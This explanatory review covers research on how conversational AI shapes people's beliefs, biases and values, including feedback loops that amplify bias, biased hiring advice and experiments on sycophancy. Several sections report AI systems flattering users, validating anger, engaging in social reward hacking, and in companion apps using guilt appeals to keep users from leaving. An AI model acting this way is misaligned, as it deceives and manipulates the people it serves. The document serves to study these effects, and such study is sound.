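# How Talking with Socially Capable AI Affects People's Values, Biases and Beliefs

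## The question and the comparisons that can answer it

Socially capable AI is software that converses, responds to emotion and keeps a stable persona well enough that people react to it as they would to a social partner. It includes general assistants such as ChatGPT and companion apps, such as Replika and Character.ai, that offer ongoing conversation with an artificial character. People bring these systems matters they would once have discussed with a friend or doctor, or kept to themselves. *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (Festor, Snels and Kleinberg, 2026) cites surveys in which 52% of American teenagers regularly used AI as a conversation partner and a third of people in the UK had used it for emotional support.

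The effects of these exchanges on people are much less clear. In *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment*, Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues (2025) concluded that researchers still lacked evidence on how value formation, cognitive biases and belief change differ when people deal with "non-sentient but increasingly socially capable" AI. That current systems are non-sentient, meaning they have no feelings or experiences, is a working assumption that Kirk and colleagues do not try to prove. Little in their account depends on it, because they hold that these exchanges affect people who perceive themselves to be in a relationship, whether or not the system feels anything.

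A single household decision can involve values, biases and beliefs, which are easy to confuse. Suppose a father is deciding whether his fourteen-year-old daughter may keep her phone in her bedroom at night. He thinks she loses an hour of sleep because of the phone. This is a belief, something he takes to be true, and a researcher would measure his agreement or confidence on a scale. He would rather she left the phone in the kitchen, which is a preference, a choice among the available options. He also holds that parents should respect a teenager's privacy. This is a value, a lasting standard that he applies to her diary and friendships as well. If he reads only the articles that agree with him about sleep, he shows confirmation bias, the tendency to seek or credit evidence that fits what one already believes. Cognitive biases are systematic errors, so he would also be biased if he guessed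 his daughter's sleep too low every night, but merely inaccurate if his guesses were sometimes too low and sometimes too high.

These can change separately. A chatbot might reverse the father's preference by convincing him that the phone does no harm, without changing his view of privacy. Evidence that someone's opinion changed in an experiment therefore doesn't by itself show that their values changed.

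### Why people respond socially to machines

In 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, wrote ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist largely by turning the user's sentences into questions. In a passage that Kirk and colleagues quote, he recalled that his secretary, who had watched him work on the program for months and knew what it was, asked him to leave the room after a few exchanges with it. This is an anecdote about one person, and Weizenbaum's daughter later objected to how he told it. In her view, the secretary needed an outlet for her feelings, and he saw only foolishness.

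Clifford Nass and colleagues turned the observation into a theory, called "computers are social actors", in the 1990s. According to the theory, people automatically apply human social rules to computers, even though they know that computers have no feelings. *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers* (Heyselaar, 2023) describes the best-known experiment, which concerned politeness. A computer presented students with twenty facts about American culture, tested them, and displayed praise for its own teaching. The students then rated the computer's performance. Ten used the same machine to give their ratings, and ten used an identical machine in another room. People tend to judge someone less harshly when that person is the one asking, and the students behaved as if this applied to the computer. The average rating was 5.6 out of 10 on the same machine and 4.5 on the other.

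Heyselaar repeated the procedure in 2022 with 132 people, following the original scripts, and found no difference between the two groups, which both gave an average of 5.7. Heyselaar argues that people treat a technology as a social actor only while it is new, and that they may stop treating chatbots this way within a generation.

The failed replication is good evidence against the claim that the response is automatic and permanent. The prediction about chatbots is less certain, because the tutoring program had no voice, face or name, called itself "this computer" and expressed no emotion, so it gave people very little to respond to. Heyselaar also allows that people today may assume all computers share data, in which case they might have been polite on both machines. Robots give people more to respond to, but *One size fits all?* reports that people in its robot study did not treat robots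 as considerately as they treat other people, even after the researchers adapted the task to suit robots, which also counts against the theory.

Kirk and colleagues take from the same tradition two conditions that a technology must meet before people respond to it socially. It must give social cues, such as a greeting, a joke or a facial expression. It must also have perceived agency, meaning that people see it as the source of a message and not a channel for someone else's. A telephone carries plenty of social cues but is only a channel. In *Source orientation in human-computer interaction*, Sundar and Nass (2000) tested whether people can respond to a computer itself as a source. They gave all participants the same session at a computer but told some that they were dealing with the computer and others that they were dealing with its programmers. Such work supported the view that people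 can respond to the computer as a source. Language models easily meet both conditions because they converse fluently and can keep up a persona.

None of this shows that people respond to a machine as strongly as to a person, or that the response affects their beliefs and values.

### How training can reward social influence

Developers train language models partly on human approval, a method called human feedback training. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes three steps. Developers first teach a language model to follow users' requests. They then collect people's preferences between answers and use them to train a reward model, a second program that scores answers. In the common version, the predicted chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)), where r_A and r_B are the answers' scores. Equal scores mean even odds, and a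 one-point lead for A means that about 73% of raters would be expected to pick it. In the last step, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Human feedback training is now only one part of what developers do after a model's initial training. They also use reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, while human feedback mostly shapes style and other qualities that are hard to specify.

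The method assumes that what people want is already settled when they rate an answer. Kirk and colleagues object that talking to a system for months may change both what people want and how they judge its replies. Other researchers have built formal models of such changing preferences. AI alignment is the work of making a system do what it ought to do. Kirk and colleagues call it socioaffective alignment when it also accounts for how the user and the system influence each other.

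When it goes wrong, the result may be what they call social reward hacking. In ordinary reward hacking, a system earns a high score in a way its designers did not intend. For example, a cleaning robot might knock over vases to have more mess to clean up. In the social version, a system uses social and emotional cues to shape a user's preferences and perceptions in ways that raise its short-term score but harm the user's long-term well-being. The score might count minutes of conversation, personal disclosures or favourable ratings.

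*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, which added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The updated model was noticeably more sycophantic, agreeing with and flattering users beyond what the evidence supported. It also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. Before the launch, users in a small trial had liked the model, but some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released the update because of the users' response and began withdrawing it three days later. Its early assessment was that several changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

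Companion apps supply a second example, which is better measured but has a less certain cause. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) had a language model play the user on popular apps and say goodbye 1,200 times. In 37% of cases, the app replied with an emotional tactic to prolong the conversation, such as appealing to guilt or hinting at something the user would miss. In experiments with 3,300 American adults, such replies raised engagement after the goodbye by up to 14 times, and people stayed out of curiosity or anger, not enjoyment. These replies would help a system score well if it were judged on conversation length. But the apps' owners also earn money from engagement and may have designed the behaviour themselves, so the study cannot show that training produced it.

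Where to draw the line is also partly subjective. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) notes that people may disagree about what counts as reward hacking and may be reluctant to report on such personal conversations. Both examples also concern what users liked or how long they stayed. To learn whether an AI changed what people believe or value, researchers need an experiment that compares the AI with a carefully chosen alternative.

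### What to compare the AI with

The meaning of a result depends on the control condition, the group that does not get the treatment. Researchers have four main choices for this group.

| Comparison for the AI partner | What differs between the groups | What a difference can show |
|---|---|---|
| No partner | The whole conversation | The AI changed something, though a person might have changed it as much |
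| A human partner, with both identified truthfully | The words and the knowledge of who wrote them | An AI has more or less influence than a person, for reasons that stay mixed together |
| The same words under another label | Only what people believe about the source | Believing that the partner is an AI makes a difference |
| Another version of the AI | One feature, such as flattery or warmth | That feature matters |

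Comparing two versions of an AI is often the most useful design for a developer deciding which version to release. It cannot show what difference having an AI partner makes, because everyone in the experiment has one. If a flattering version changes people's beliefs more than the other version does, for example, a flattering person might have had the same effect.

Experiments on how people judge emotions in faces have compared an AI partner with a human one, but the result of such a comparison can reverse depending on whether people know the source. *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?* cites a study in which people rated AI-written vaccination messages above those of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, when they weren't told the source. When they knew the source, they preferred the agency's messages. Both findings are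 correct, but the first is about how people rate the messages alone, and the second is about how they rate them when they know who wrote them.

### Separating the words from the label

The source of a message is the person or AI that produced it, and the label is what the recipient is told about the source. Researchers can vary the two independently in a two-by-two design, where two of the four groups receive a false label.

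Take the father again, along with several hundred other parents, and give each of them a page of advice that a phone in the bedroom is fine. The researchers measure how far each parent moves towards the advice on a scale from 0 to 100. These averages, in percentage points, are invented:

| | Label: "written by a person" | Label: "written by an AI" |
|---|---|---|
| A person wrote it | 10 | 6 |
| An AI wrote it | 16 | 12 |

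The effect of the source is the difference between the rows. AI-written advice moved parents by an average of (16 + 12) / 2 = 14 points and human-written advice by (10 + 6) / 2 = 8, a difference of 6 points. The effect of the label is the difference between the columns. Advice labeled as AI-written moved parents by an average of (6 + 12) / 2 = 9 points and advice labeled as human-written by (10 + 16) / 2 = 13, so believing that an AI wrote the advice, correctly or not, reduced its effect by 4 points.

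A study with only truthful labels would have compared 12 with 10 and found a 2-point advantage for AI. That figure combines a 6-point gain and a 4-point loss, so it would mislead anyone who wanted to know what happens when people forget or never learn that they are dealing with an AI.

In the table, the AI label reduces the effect of advice by 4 points, whoever wrote it. If AI-written advice had moved parents by only 8 points when labeled as AI, the label would have reduced the effect of AI-written advice by 8 points and that of human-written advice by 4. Statisticians call this an interaction, and it would mean that no single figure describes the effect of the label.

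Festor and colleagues used this design to study relationship advice written by people and by GPT-4. In their first experiment, 641 people rated the quality of the advice from 1 to 5. The human texts averaged 3.64 when labelled as human and 3.52 when labelled as AI; the GPT-4 texts averaged 4.13 and 3.91. The GPT-4 texts were rated higher overall, with a standardised effect size (Cohen's d) of 0.41. Cohen's d is the difference between averages divided by the spread of the scores, and by convention 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. The label had no statistically significant effect. But 288 of the original 931 participants could not recall their instructions, so a second experiment with 500 people repeated the label on every page. This time people rated advice lower when it was labelled as AI (d = 0.26), and they still rated AI-written advice higher (d = 0.53). The size of a label effect may therefore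 depend a good deal on how often people see the label.

For closeness to a partner, the balance between the effects of label and authorship was different. Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues (2026), in *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*, had 334 students exchange answers to personal questions with a partner. Either other students or PaLM 2, a Google model, had written the partner's answers beforehand. On a nine-step scale, students felt closer to partners labelled as human (4.17) than to those labelled as AI (3.72). The model's answers produced slightly more closeness than the human ones (4.11 against 3.77), but a gap that large would occur by chance about 8% of the time. The article's full title adds that AI outperforms humans "only when labelled as human". This implies that the effect of authorship depended on the label,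 but the test for such an interaction did not detect one.

Experiments that vary only the label have also produced conflicting results. In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* (Reis, Reis and Kunde, 2024), people rated medical advice as more empathic (d = 0.27) and more reliable (d = 0.28) when they thought a human had given it. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, an AI label hardly changed how much messages persuaded Americans in 2024, whereas in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, a human label made a chatbot clearly more persuasive. One plausible reading is that a label affects how warm a message seems more consistently than whether it persuades.

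The two-by-two design works best with prepared text, which both Festor and colleagues and Kleinert and colleagues used. A live conversation is harder to hold constant under two labels because each reply depends on the last. Both studies also used models available by early 2024, and newer ones may write more persuasively. Kirk and colleagues observe that much of what researchers know about people and computers comes from single sessions, which are too short for anyone to build a shared history with a chatbot.

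## How a slightly biased AI makes people's judgements more biased

People can pick up systematic errors from whoever they work with. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) studied what happens when people work with an AI that learned its errors from people, in experiments with 1,401 participants in total. In the main experiment, a small bias passed from people to an AI and then to other people. For comparison, the researchers also tested a chain made up only of people.

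### From people to a network and back

Fifty people saw arrays of twelve faces, each array for half a second, and said whether the faces were, on average, more sad or more happy. Each face had a score from 1 (entirely sad) to 50 (entirely happy). For every array, the researchers made a mirror version by subtracting each score from 51, so that a face scoring 21 became one scoring 30. Exactly half of the arrays were therefore more sad, so anyone who said "more sad" more than half the time was making a systematic error.

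Glickman and Sharot measured the error as

bias = (C₁ + C₂ + … + Cₙ) / n − 0.5

where n is the number of arrays and each C is 1 for the answer "more sad" and 0 for "more happy". Someone who calls 53 of 100 arrays more sad has a bias of 53/100 − 0.5 = 0.03, or 3 percentage points. That was almost exactly the average result. Most of it came from the first quarter of the trials, when people said "more sad" 57% of the time. Afterwards they did so 52% of the time, so they seem to have been correcting themselves.

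The researchers then used the 5,000 answers to train a convolutional neural network, a program that learns to classify images from labelled examples. The network classified 65% of a new, balanced set of arrays as more sad, a bias of 15 points, compared with 3 points in the answers it was trained on.

In the last step, 50 new people first judged 150 arrays alone and said "more sad" 49.9% of the time, which shows no overall bias. They then judged 300 more, and for each one they gave an answer, saw the network's answer and could change their own. When the network disagreed, they switched 33% of the time, whereas people with no partner changed their minds on 4% of trials. People's initial answers are more telling than this ordinary advice-taking, because they show what people had absorbed from earlier arrays. Those initial answers were "more sad" 50.7% of the time in the first block of 50 arrays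 and 61.4% in the sixth and last block.

The human-only chain passed on no detectable bias and did not measurably amplify it. A second set of people studied the first participants' answers and then judged new arrays alone. They said "more sad" 54.8% of the time, not significantly different from the original 53%. A third set worked with the second set's answers and said "more sad" 51.5% of the time, compared with 50.6% before they started, a difference well within chance.

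### Why the network exaggerated the bias

A network trained on the correct answers was 96% accurate and had almost no bias, so the network's design alone did not cause the exaggeration. Glickman and Sharot suspected that noise, meaning inconsistency in the answers, was the cause, and tested this by training the network on four sets of answers.

| Training answers | Share that were correct | Bias in the answers | Bias of the network |
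|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 100% | 0 points | 1 point |
| Correct answers with 3% switched to "more sad" | 97% | 3 points | 3 points |
| Participants' answers | 63% | 3 points | 15 points |
| Random answers that lean towards "more sad" | 50% | 3 points | 50 points |

The last network classified every array as more sad, because training favours whatever matches the training answers most often. If the answers were random except that 53% of them were "more sad", the faces would not help to predict them. A network that answered "more sad" 53% of the time would then match the training answers in 0.53 × 0.53 + 0.47 × 0.47 = 50.2% of cases, while one that always answered "more sad" would match 53%. When the answers follow the faces closely, always answering "more sad" would produce many mismatches, so the network relies on the faces. The participants' answers lay between these two cases.

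In *Data Feedback Loops*, Taori and Hashimoto studied models whose outputs end up in later training data. They found that bias amplification is closely linked to whether those outputs behave like samples from the original data. The face network fits this pattern. If it had output "more sad" as often as people chose that answer, it would have preserved their bias without amplifying it.

Large language models can also be more biased than people. *Like humans, language models demonstrate face-to-character biases* (Lehr, Lothe and Banaji, 2026) found that GPT-4o and other models were more biased than human participants when judging people's competence from their faces. The researchers told the models to go with their instincts when unsure, which may have inflated the result, and nobody has shown that noise in the training data explains the larger bias.

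### What the answers did and what the label did

Glickman and Sharot added two more groups of fifty to separate the effect of the answers from that of the label. One group saw the network's answers labelled as human, and the other saw people's answers labelled as AI.

| Who gave the answers | Label | Rise in "more sad" answers above baseline | Answers changed after a disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
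| The network | AI | 6.4 points | 33% |
| The network | Human | 3.9 points | 17% |
| People | AI | 2.5 points | 32% |
| People | Human | 0.9 points | 11% |

The rise is smaller than the 11 points at the end because it is an average over all six blocks. The network's answers raised bias by about 3.5 points more than people's answers did, averaged over the two labels. The AI label added about 2 points, averaged over the two sources. So the content of the answers accounts for roughly three-fifths of the gap between the AI chain and the human chain, and the label for the rest. The evidence for the label is weaker, because its average effect was not statistically significant, although its growth over the blocks was.

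The AI label had a larger effect on how often people changed their answers, raising the rate by about 18 percentage points, compared with about 3 for the network's answers. People deferred to whatever they took to be an AI, but how much bias they absorbed depended more on the answers themselves. Glickman and Sharot suggest that participants may have thought an AI would be better than a person at this task. If so, learning from it was reasonable, even though it left them more biased. Festor and colleagues, by contrast, found that an AI label lowered people's ratings of relationship advice.

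The network's answers may have had a larger effect for reasons that have little to do with AI as such. The network was biased towards "more sad" by 15 points, compared with about 5 for the human partners. A trained network is also more consistent than a crowd of people, which makes its bias easier to learn. An equally biased and consistent person might have taught the same bias, but no group in the experiment had such a partner.

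### Random errors, accurate advice and influence that people miss

Glickman and Sharot gave 120 people a different task to find out which kinds of error people pick up. Participants watched 100 moving dots for a second and estimated what percentage were moving to the right. They worked in turn with three simple programs, all described as AI. One was always correct. Another overestimated by 25 percentage points on average. The third made errors of about the same size, but randomly in either direction.

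On each trial, people gave their own estimate and decided how much weight to give the program before they saw its answer, so they could not simply copy it. They overestimated by 2.7 points when working with the biased program, compared with 0.6 when they had worked alone. People picked up only a small part of the program's bias. The random program was just as inaccurate but caused no detectable bias. In a follow-up, fifty people who worked with the biased program for five blocks overestimated by 5 points, a fifth of the program's own error.

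The accurate program improved people's judgements, reducing their average error from 15.0 points to 13.5. In a separate follow-up with only that program, the average error fell by 3.6 points. People therefore learn from both good and bad AI answers, and the gains from accurate advice grew with practice, as the bias did.

Participants misjudged how much the programs had influenced them. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated the accurate program as more influential than the biased one, but Glickman and Sharot found no difference in the size of the two effects. That comparison is rough, because the researchers had to put a gain in accuracy and a gain in bias on a common scale. A safer conclusion is that participants did not recognise the biased program as especially influential. They rated its effect on them about the same as that of the random program, which had not biased them.

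The last experiment used a real product, Stable Diffusion, which makes pictures from written descriptions. It drew white men in 85% of its portraits of "a financial manager", though only 44% of financial managers in the United States are men of any race. Before and after seeing such portraits, fifty people looked at six faces at a time and chose the person most likely to be a financial manager. They picked the white man 32% of the time before and 38% after. Among fifty others who saw abstract patterns instead, the figure went from 28% to 27%. The portraits therefore changed people's judgements, though stock photographs with the same imbalance might have had the same effect.

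### Stereotypes and hiring

AI advice can also strengthen or reverse people's existing biases. In *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction*, Allan, Azcona and colleagues (2025) showed 782 people photographs of strangers and asked them to choose the words that best fitted each person's character. Earlier participants had rated every word for how strongly it suggested a stereotypical man or woman. The study measured stereotyping as the difference between the average ratings of the words chosen for men and for women. People did the task alone and then with recommendations they believed an AI had made by analysing the faces.

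In all four experiments, people stereotyped when working alone. They did so more when recommendations fitted the stereotypes. When recommendations contradicted the stereotypes, the bias reversed, and people chose more masculine words for women than for men. In the second experiment, people's choices showed 46% of the bias built into the stereotypical recommendations but only 29% of the opposite bias. The opposite bias had less effect because people were less willing to describe men in feminine terms, although they accepted masculine words for women as readily as feminine ones.

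*No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) tested a higher-stakes decision by asking 528 Americans to choose three of five job applicants to interview. Four applicants were qualified and had résumés matched for quality. Two of these four were white, and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic. The fifth applicant was unqualified. The researchers wrote the AI's recommendations themselves, and set the "moderate" bias at the rate at which three real language models had preferred white applicants.

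Because people had to pick three applicants, they nearly always chose two from one group and one from the other. For well-paid jobs, white applicants were the majority in 49% of choices made without AI. With moderately biased advice, the figure was 75% when the AI favoured white applicants and 25% when it favoured the others, almost exactly matching the AI's own rates. The figure was 90% when the AI recommended only white applicants and 9% when it recommended no white applicants.

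The effect on applicants is smaller than these percentages make it look. A white majority means that white applicants get two of the three interview places, so a rise from 49% to 90% increases their share of interviews from about 50% to about 63%. That is still a large effect for a recommendation that had nothing to do with merit. However, the matched résumés gave people little reason to prefer anyone, so they could follow the AI without choosing weaker candidates. Reviewers might follow it less when candidates are clearly unequal.

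Many employers rely on human review to catch this kind of bias. The University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) quotes the lead author, Kyra Wilson: "Unless bias is obvious, people were perfectly willing to accept the AI's biases." But participants largely went along with obvious bias too. Even those who called the AI's recommendations unimportant were influenced by them. Advice that strongly favoured the stereotypical candidates changed these participants' choices by only 4 points, but equally strong advice against the stereotype changed them by 49. They may have recognised the bias only when it matched a familiar prejudice.

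Both studies compared biased AI advice with neutral advice or no advice, but not with advice from a biased colleague. In both, the recommendations stayed on the screen while people chose. The studies therefore measured how far people followed biased advice, whereas the face experiment measured what people had learned from it.

*Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (Marin-Llobet, Lehr and Banaji, 2026) treats the hiring result as part of a loop in which biased decisions become training data and make the next model more biased. This is plausible, but Wilson and colleagues didn't train a new model, and Glickman and Sharot stopped after one round of the loop, without retraining their network on the answers of the people who had interacted with it. The studies also don't show whether the bias would keep growing across a population.

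### What remains when the AI is switched off

No independent team appears to have replicated the whole process, in which a network learns a bias from people and people then pick it up from the network. The last step, in which people adopt a biased AI's errors, has better support. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, Vicente and Matute (2023) had people classify medical samples with help from a biased AI. They found that participants kept making the AI's errors when they later worked alone.

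In a follow-up, *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute (2026) tested whether a warning would prevent this. Participants decided whether tissue samples showed a disease by judging whether dark or light cells were more common. A fictitious AI gave correct advice except on samples with 40% dark cells, which it always got wrong. Students who had heard nothing about its reliability misclassified 29% of those samples with the AI's help and 19% after it was gone. Students told that 20% of its advice was wrong misclassified 13% and 7%, though the difference between the groups was statistically reliable only late in the phase with AI help. In the second experiment, a general warning about errors and bias reduced the errors people kept making after the AI was gone. But in the third, people who were warned and had the AI still made more errors than people who had never had it.

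The students who received no warning estimated that the AI had been wrong 22% of the time, which was close to the true figure of 17%, but they still followed it when it was wrong. People can evidently know roughly how often an AI is wrong without knowing when it is misleading them.

The rise in "more sad" answers in the face experiment could mean that people came to see the faces differently, or that they saw them as before but needed less evidence to give that answer. Signal detection theory, a standard method in the study of perception, separates the ability to tell two things apart from the threshold for reporting one of them. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) used it and found that AI recommendations made people more willing to say yes but left their overall performance unchanged. Herrera-Poyatos, Peláez-González and colleagues (2026), in *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind*,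 raise the same problem for studies of medical training, where better accuracy after working with an AI could reflect real learning or only a shifted threshold.

Glickman and Sharot did not test how long the bias lasts. Vicente and Matute's unassisted phase came immediately after the assisted one, so it shows that the bias persists for minutes after the advice stops, but provides little evidence about whether it lasts for weeks.

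### How much of the effect is social

Hardly any of the systems in these experiments were socially capable. The face network gave one of two answers, and the dots programs gave a number. The people who saw the Stable Diffusion portraits did not interact with the model. In the hiring and tissue experiments, the researchers wrote the "AI" advice themselves. A biased source can evidently make people more biased without conversation, warmth or a persona.

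The label results also count against a social explanation. Psychologists distinguish informational influence, the wish to be right, from normative influence, the wish to stay on good terms with others. If participants in the face experiment had been trying to please their partner, they would probably have changed their answers more often when they thought the partner was a person. They changed them two to three times as often when they thought it was an AI, which is consistent with their believing the AI was more accurate. This evidence is indirect, since Glickman and Sharot did not ask participants why they changed their answers.

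Allan and colleagues came closest to testing what fluent language adds. In their first two experiments the recommendations were single words, and in the last two they were descriptions of about thirty words by GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from 2022. The descriptions moved people against stereotypes more than single words did (d = 0.46), but were no better at moving them towards stereotypes. This compares separate experiments with different participants, and the descriptions may have worked because they gave something like a reason. Participants also could not reply to the descriptions.

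A chatbot could bias people in a way that none of these experiments were designed to test. A sycophantic chatbot's errors depend on what the user already believes, whereas the face network was biased towards "more sad" regardless of what its partner thought.

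## Advice from an AI that agrees with the user

A sycophantic AI pushes a cautious investor towards caution and a bold one towards risk, so the two effects can cancel out when averaged. Researchers therefore measure how sure people become of their own position, or how far apart people with opposite initial leanings end up. Two large studies from 2026 took these approaches, and their results seem to conflict.

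### Advice about a quarrel

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) report in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* that 11 AI models affirmed users' actions in personal matters 49% more often than people did.

The 49% figure is almost certainly a difference in percentage points. On general requests for advice, people affirmed the user's action 39% of the time, and the models' average was 48 points higher, at about 87%. The models therefore affirmed users more than twice as often as people did, whereas "49 percent more likely" would mean a rate of only 58%. The second set of questions came from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and readers vote on who was at fault. Cheng and colleagues chose 2,000 posts in which readers had found the writer at fault, so the human rate was zero and a percentage increase can't be calculated. The models said the writer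 was not at fault in 51% of these cases.

The human rate is zero because the researchers chose only posts with a guilty verdict, although some readers surely disagreed with those verdicts. The 87% covers only answers that clearly approved or disapproved, which for a typical model was 885 of the 3,027 general questions. The researchers set aside neutral and indirectly approving answers because raters could not reliably tell them apart. Under other ways of counting those answers, the models still affirmed users far more than people did.

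Cheng and colleagues then tested the effects of such answers in three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two, people imagined themselves in one of four quarrels from the Reddit forum and read a reply that either took their side or agreed with the forum that they were wrong. In the third, people recalled a real quarrel of their own and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. Everyone then rated, from 1 to 7, how right they had been and how willing they were to repair the relationship, for example by apologising. The table shows how much higher or lower the ratings were after a sycophantic reply than after a critical one.

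| Experiment | People | "I was in the right" | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined quarrel, warm or neutral tone | 804 | +2.04 points | −1.45 points |
| Imagined quarrel, reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 points | −1.03 points |
| Own quarrel, live chat | 800 | +1.04 points | −0.49 points |

The effects were smallest for people's own quarrels, perhaps because they already had firm views about them. People's messages to the other person also differed. Of those who had read a critical reply, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read a sycophantic one. The sycophantic replies mentioned the other person's point of view less often, which may explain part of the effect.

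Neither a warm tone nor the label saying whether a person or an AI wrote the reply made a detectable difference to either rating. The label is the only part of the study that tests the effect of having an AI partner. When people thought a person had written the reply, they trusted it more, rated it more highly and were keener to return for advice, but it changed their view of the quarrel about as much whichever they believed. A friend who sent the same flattering message might therefore do as much harm, though friends seem to send such messages less often.

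The study's main weakness is its comparison group. An earlier version of the paper with the same title (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) gives the instructions for the live chats. One chatbot had to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". The difference of 1.04 points could mean that the first chatbot made people surer of themselves, that the second made them doubt themselves, or both. The researchers left out a neutral chatbot because people often took neutral replies as approval, and they didn't include a group that received no advice. Nobody knew who had been at fault in the situations discussed in the live chats, so some of the people who became surer may have been right.

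### Thirty decisions with and without a chatbot

In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) compared decisions made after talking to a chatbot with decisions made without one. They gave 1,510 American adults ten decisions each, drawn from a set of thirty that other economists had assembled. Some had a correct answer, such as working out a tax bill. Others depended on taste or conscience, such as how much of $3 to give to a stranger. People read about each decision, said which way they were leaning, and then either decided straight away or first talked to the chatbot for about three minutes. The chatbot ran on GPT-4o or GPT-5.2, two OpenAI models, with instructions meant to make it resemble ordinary ChatGPT.

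The AI was sycophantic. On average, 62% of the arguments it raised supported the user's leaning, and it was more agreeable than critical in all thirty tasks. Conlon and Schwardmann sent the same opening messages to 102 other models from 17 companies, including leading models of September 2026, and every one also gave more supporting than opposing arguments. They found no significant trend in sycophancy since 2024.

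The main outcome was the gap between the final choices of people who had leaned in opposite directions. Without a chatbot, the gap was 1.03 standard deviations, a measure of how widely choices are spread. The chatbot narrowed it by 0.22, or about a fifth, and both sides moved towards the middle by similar amounts. The estimated gap shrank in 25 of the 30 tasks, though only ten of those reductions were at least marginally significant on their own. The only marginally significant increase was in a task that asked what people would pay for coffee.

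One of the published conversations shows how a chatbot can flatter someone and still moderate their views. A participant had to divide $1,000 between a savings account and a stock fund, and leaned towards savings. The chatbot praised the peace of mind that savings bring, but also mentioned the fund's possible gains and suggested investing $200 in it, which the participant did.

Most experts predicted the wrong direction for this effect. Of 249 researchers in economics, psychology, computer science and related fields, 82% expected a sycophantic chatbot to push people further apart. The survey may have encouraged that answer, since it defined sycophancy and asked about it first. The effect was also smaller on the survey's measure, at 0.13 standard deviations, because that measure treated three yes-or-no decisions differently, but the direction was the same.

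Whether convergence is an improvement depends on the task. On questions with a correct answer, people who had talked to the chatbot made smaller errors, by 0.12 standard deviations. But when the right choice depends on the person, as with how much risk to take with savings, becoming more like others may move someone away from what suits them. People felt more confident about such decisions after the chat, but that is weak evidence that they had decided better.

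### Why both results can be right

Much of the conflict disappears when the two studies make the same comparison. Conlon and Schwardmann also tested a more sycophantic chatbot, with an added instruction to help people feel confident in their leaning. It raised supporting arguments 77% of the time. This chatbot left people 0.18 standard deviations further apart than the ordinary chatbot did, and about as far apart as people who had used no chatbot.

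Cheng and colleagues made the same kind of comparison between two versions of an AI, with a similar result, in that more agreement left people closer to where they started. With only those two groups, this experiment would have seemed to show a chatbot driving people apart, though neither version pushed them further apart than they would have been alone. Similarly, the sycophantic replies about quarrels in Cheng and colleagues' study may have made people surer than they would otherwise have been, or may only have failed to make them reconsider. Their comparison does not show which happened.

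The studies also differed in how sycophantic their chatbots were. Cheng and colleagues checked that their sycophantic chatbot endorsed users' actions about as often as commercial systems did. But a chatbot can endorse an action and still raise objections, and one instructed to treat the user's conduct as justified is unlikely to raise many. In Conlon and Schwardmann's study, almost two-fifths of the ordinary chatbot's arguments went against the user. Across that study's tasks, the balance of arguments predicted people's choices better than agreement or flattery did.

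The outcomes measured may also matter, though the evidence for this is weaker. Rating one's own conduct in a quarrel involves pride more than estimating a tax bill does. A chatbot can also calculate the tax, but it has only the user's account of the quarrel. Conlon and Schwardmann found more convergence in conversations that contained more facts, which suggests there would be less when the chatbot has few independent facts to offer. However, they found no significant difference between moral decisions and others, though their moral decisions mostly involved small sums and strangers, and none required people to admit that they had wronged someone they knew.

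### Subtracting the expected slant

It is still odd that people should hear mostly supporting arguments and move the other way. Conlon and Schwardmann offer a simple model in which users know that an AI flatters them and correct for it. The AI has its own estimate of the right answer but shifts it towards the user's leaning before reporting it. The user subtracts the shift they expect and then averages the result with their own view:

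final view = (1 − w) × own view + w × (reported estimate − expected slant)

A slant is positive if it raises the estimate and negative if it lowers it. The weight w, between 0 and 1, is larger when users are unsure of themselves, when the AI is well informed, and when its slant is predictable.

Suppose the father from the earlier example thinks his daughter loses 60 minutes of sleep a night because of the phone, and her mother thinks she loses 20. Each parent asks an AI whose own estimate is 40, and gives its advice a weight of one half. These numbers are invented, but the arithmetic follows the model.

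| Slant of the AI | Slant the parents expect | Estimates the AI reports to him and her | Their final views | Gap between them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | – | – | 60 and 20 | 40 |
| 10 minutes | 10 minutes | 50 and 30 | 50 and 30 | 20 |
| 10 minutes | None | 50 and 30 | 55 and 25 | 30 |
| 25 minutes | 10 minutes | 65 and 15 | 57.5 and 22.5 | 35 |
| 35 minutes | 10 minutes | 75 and 5 | 62.5 and 17.5 | 45 |

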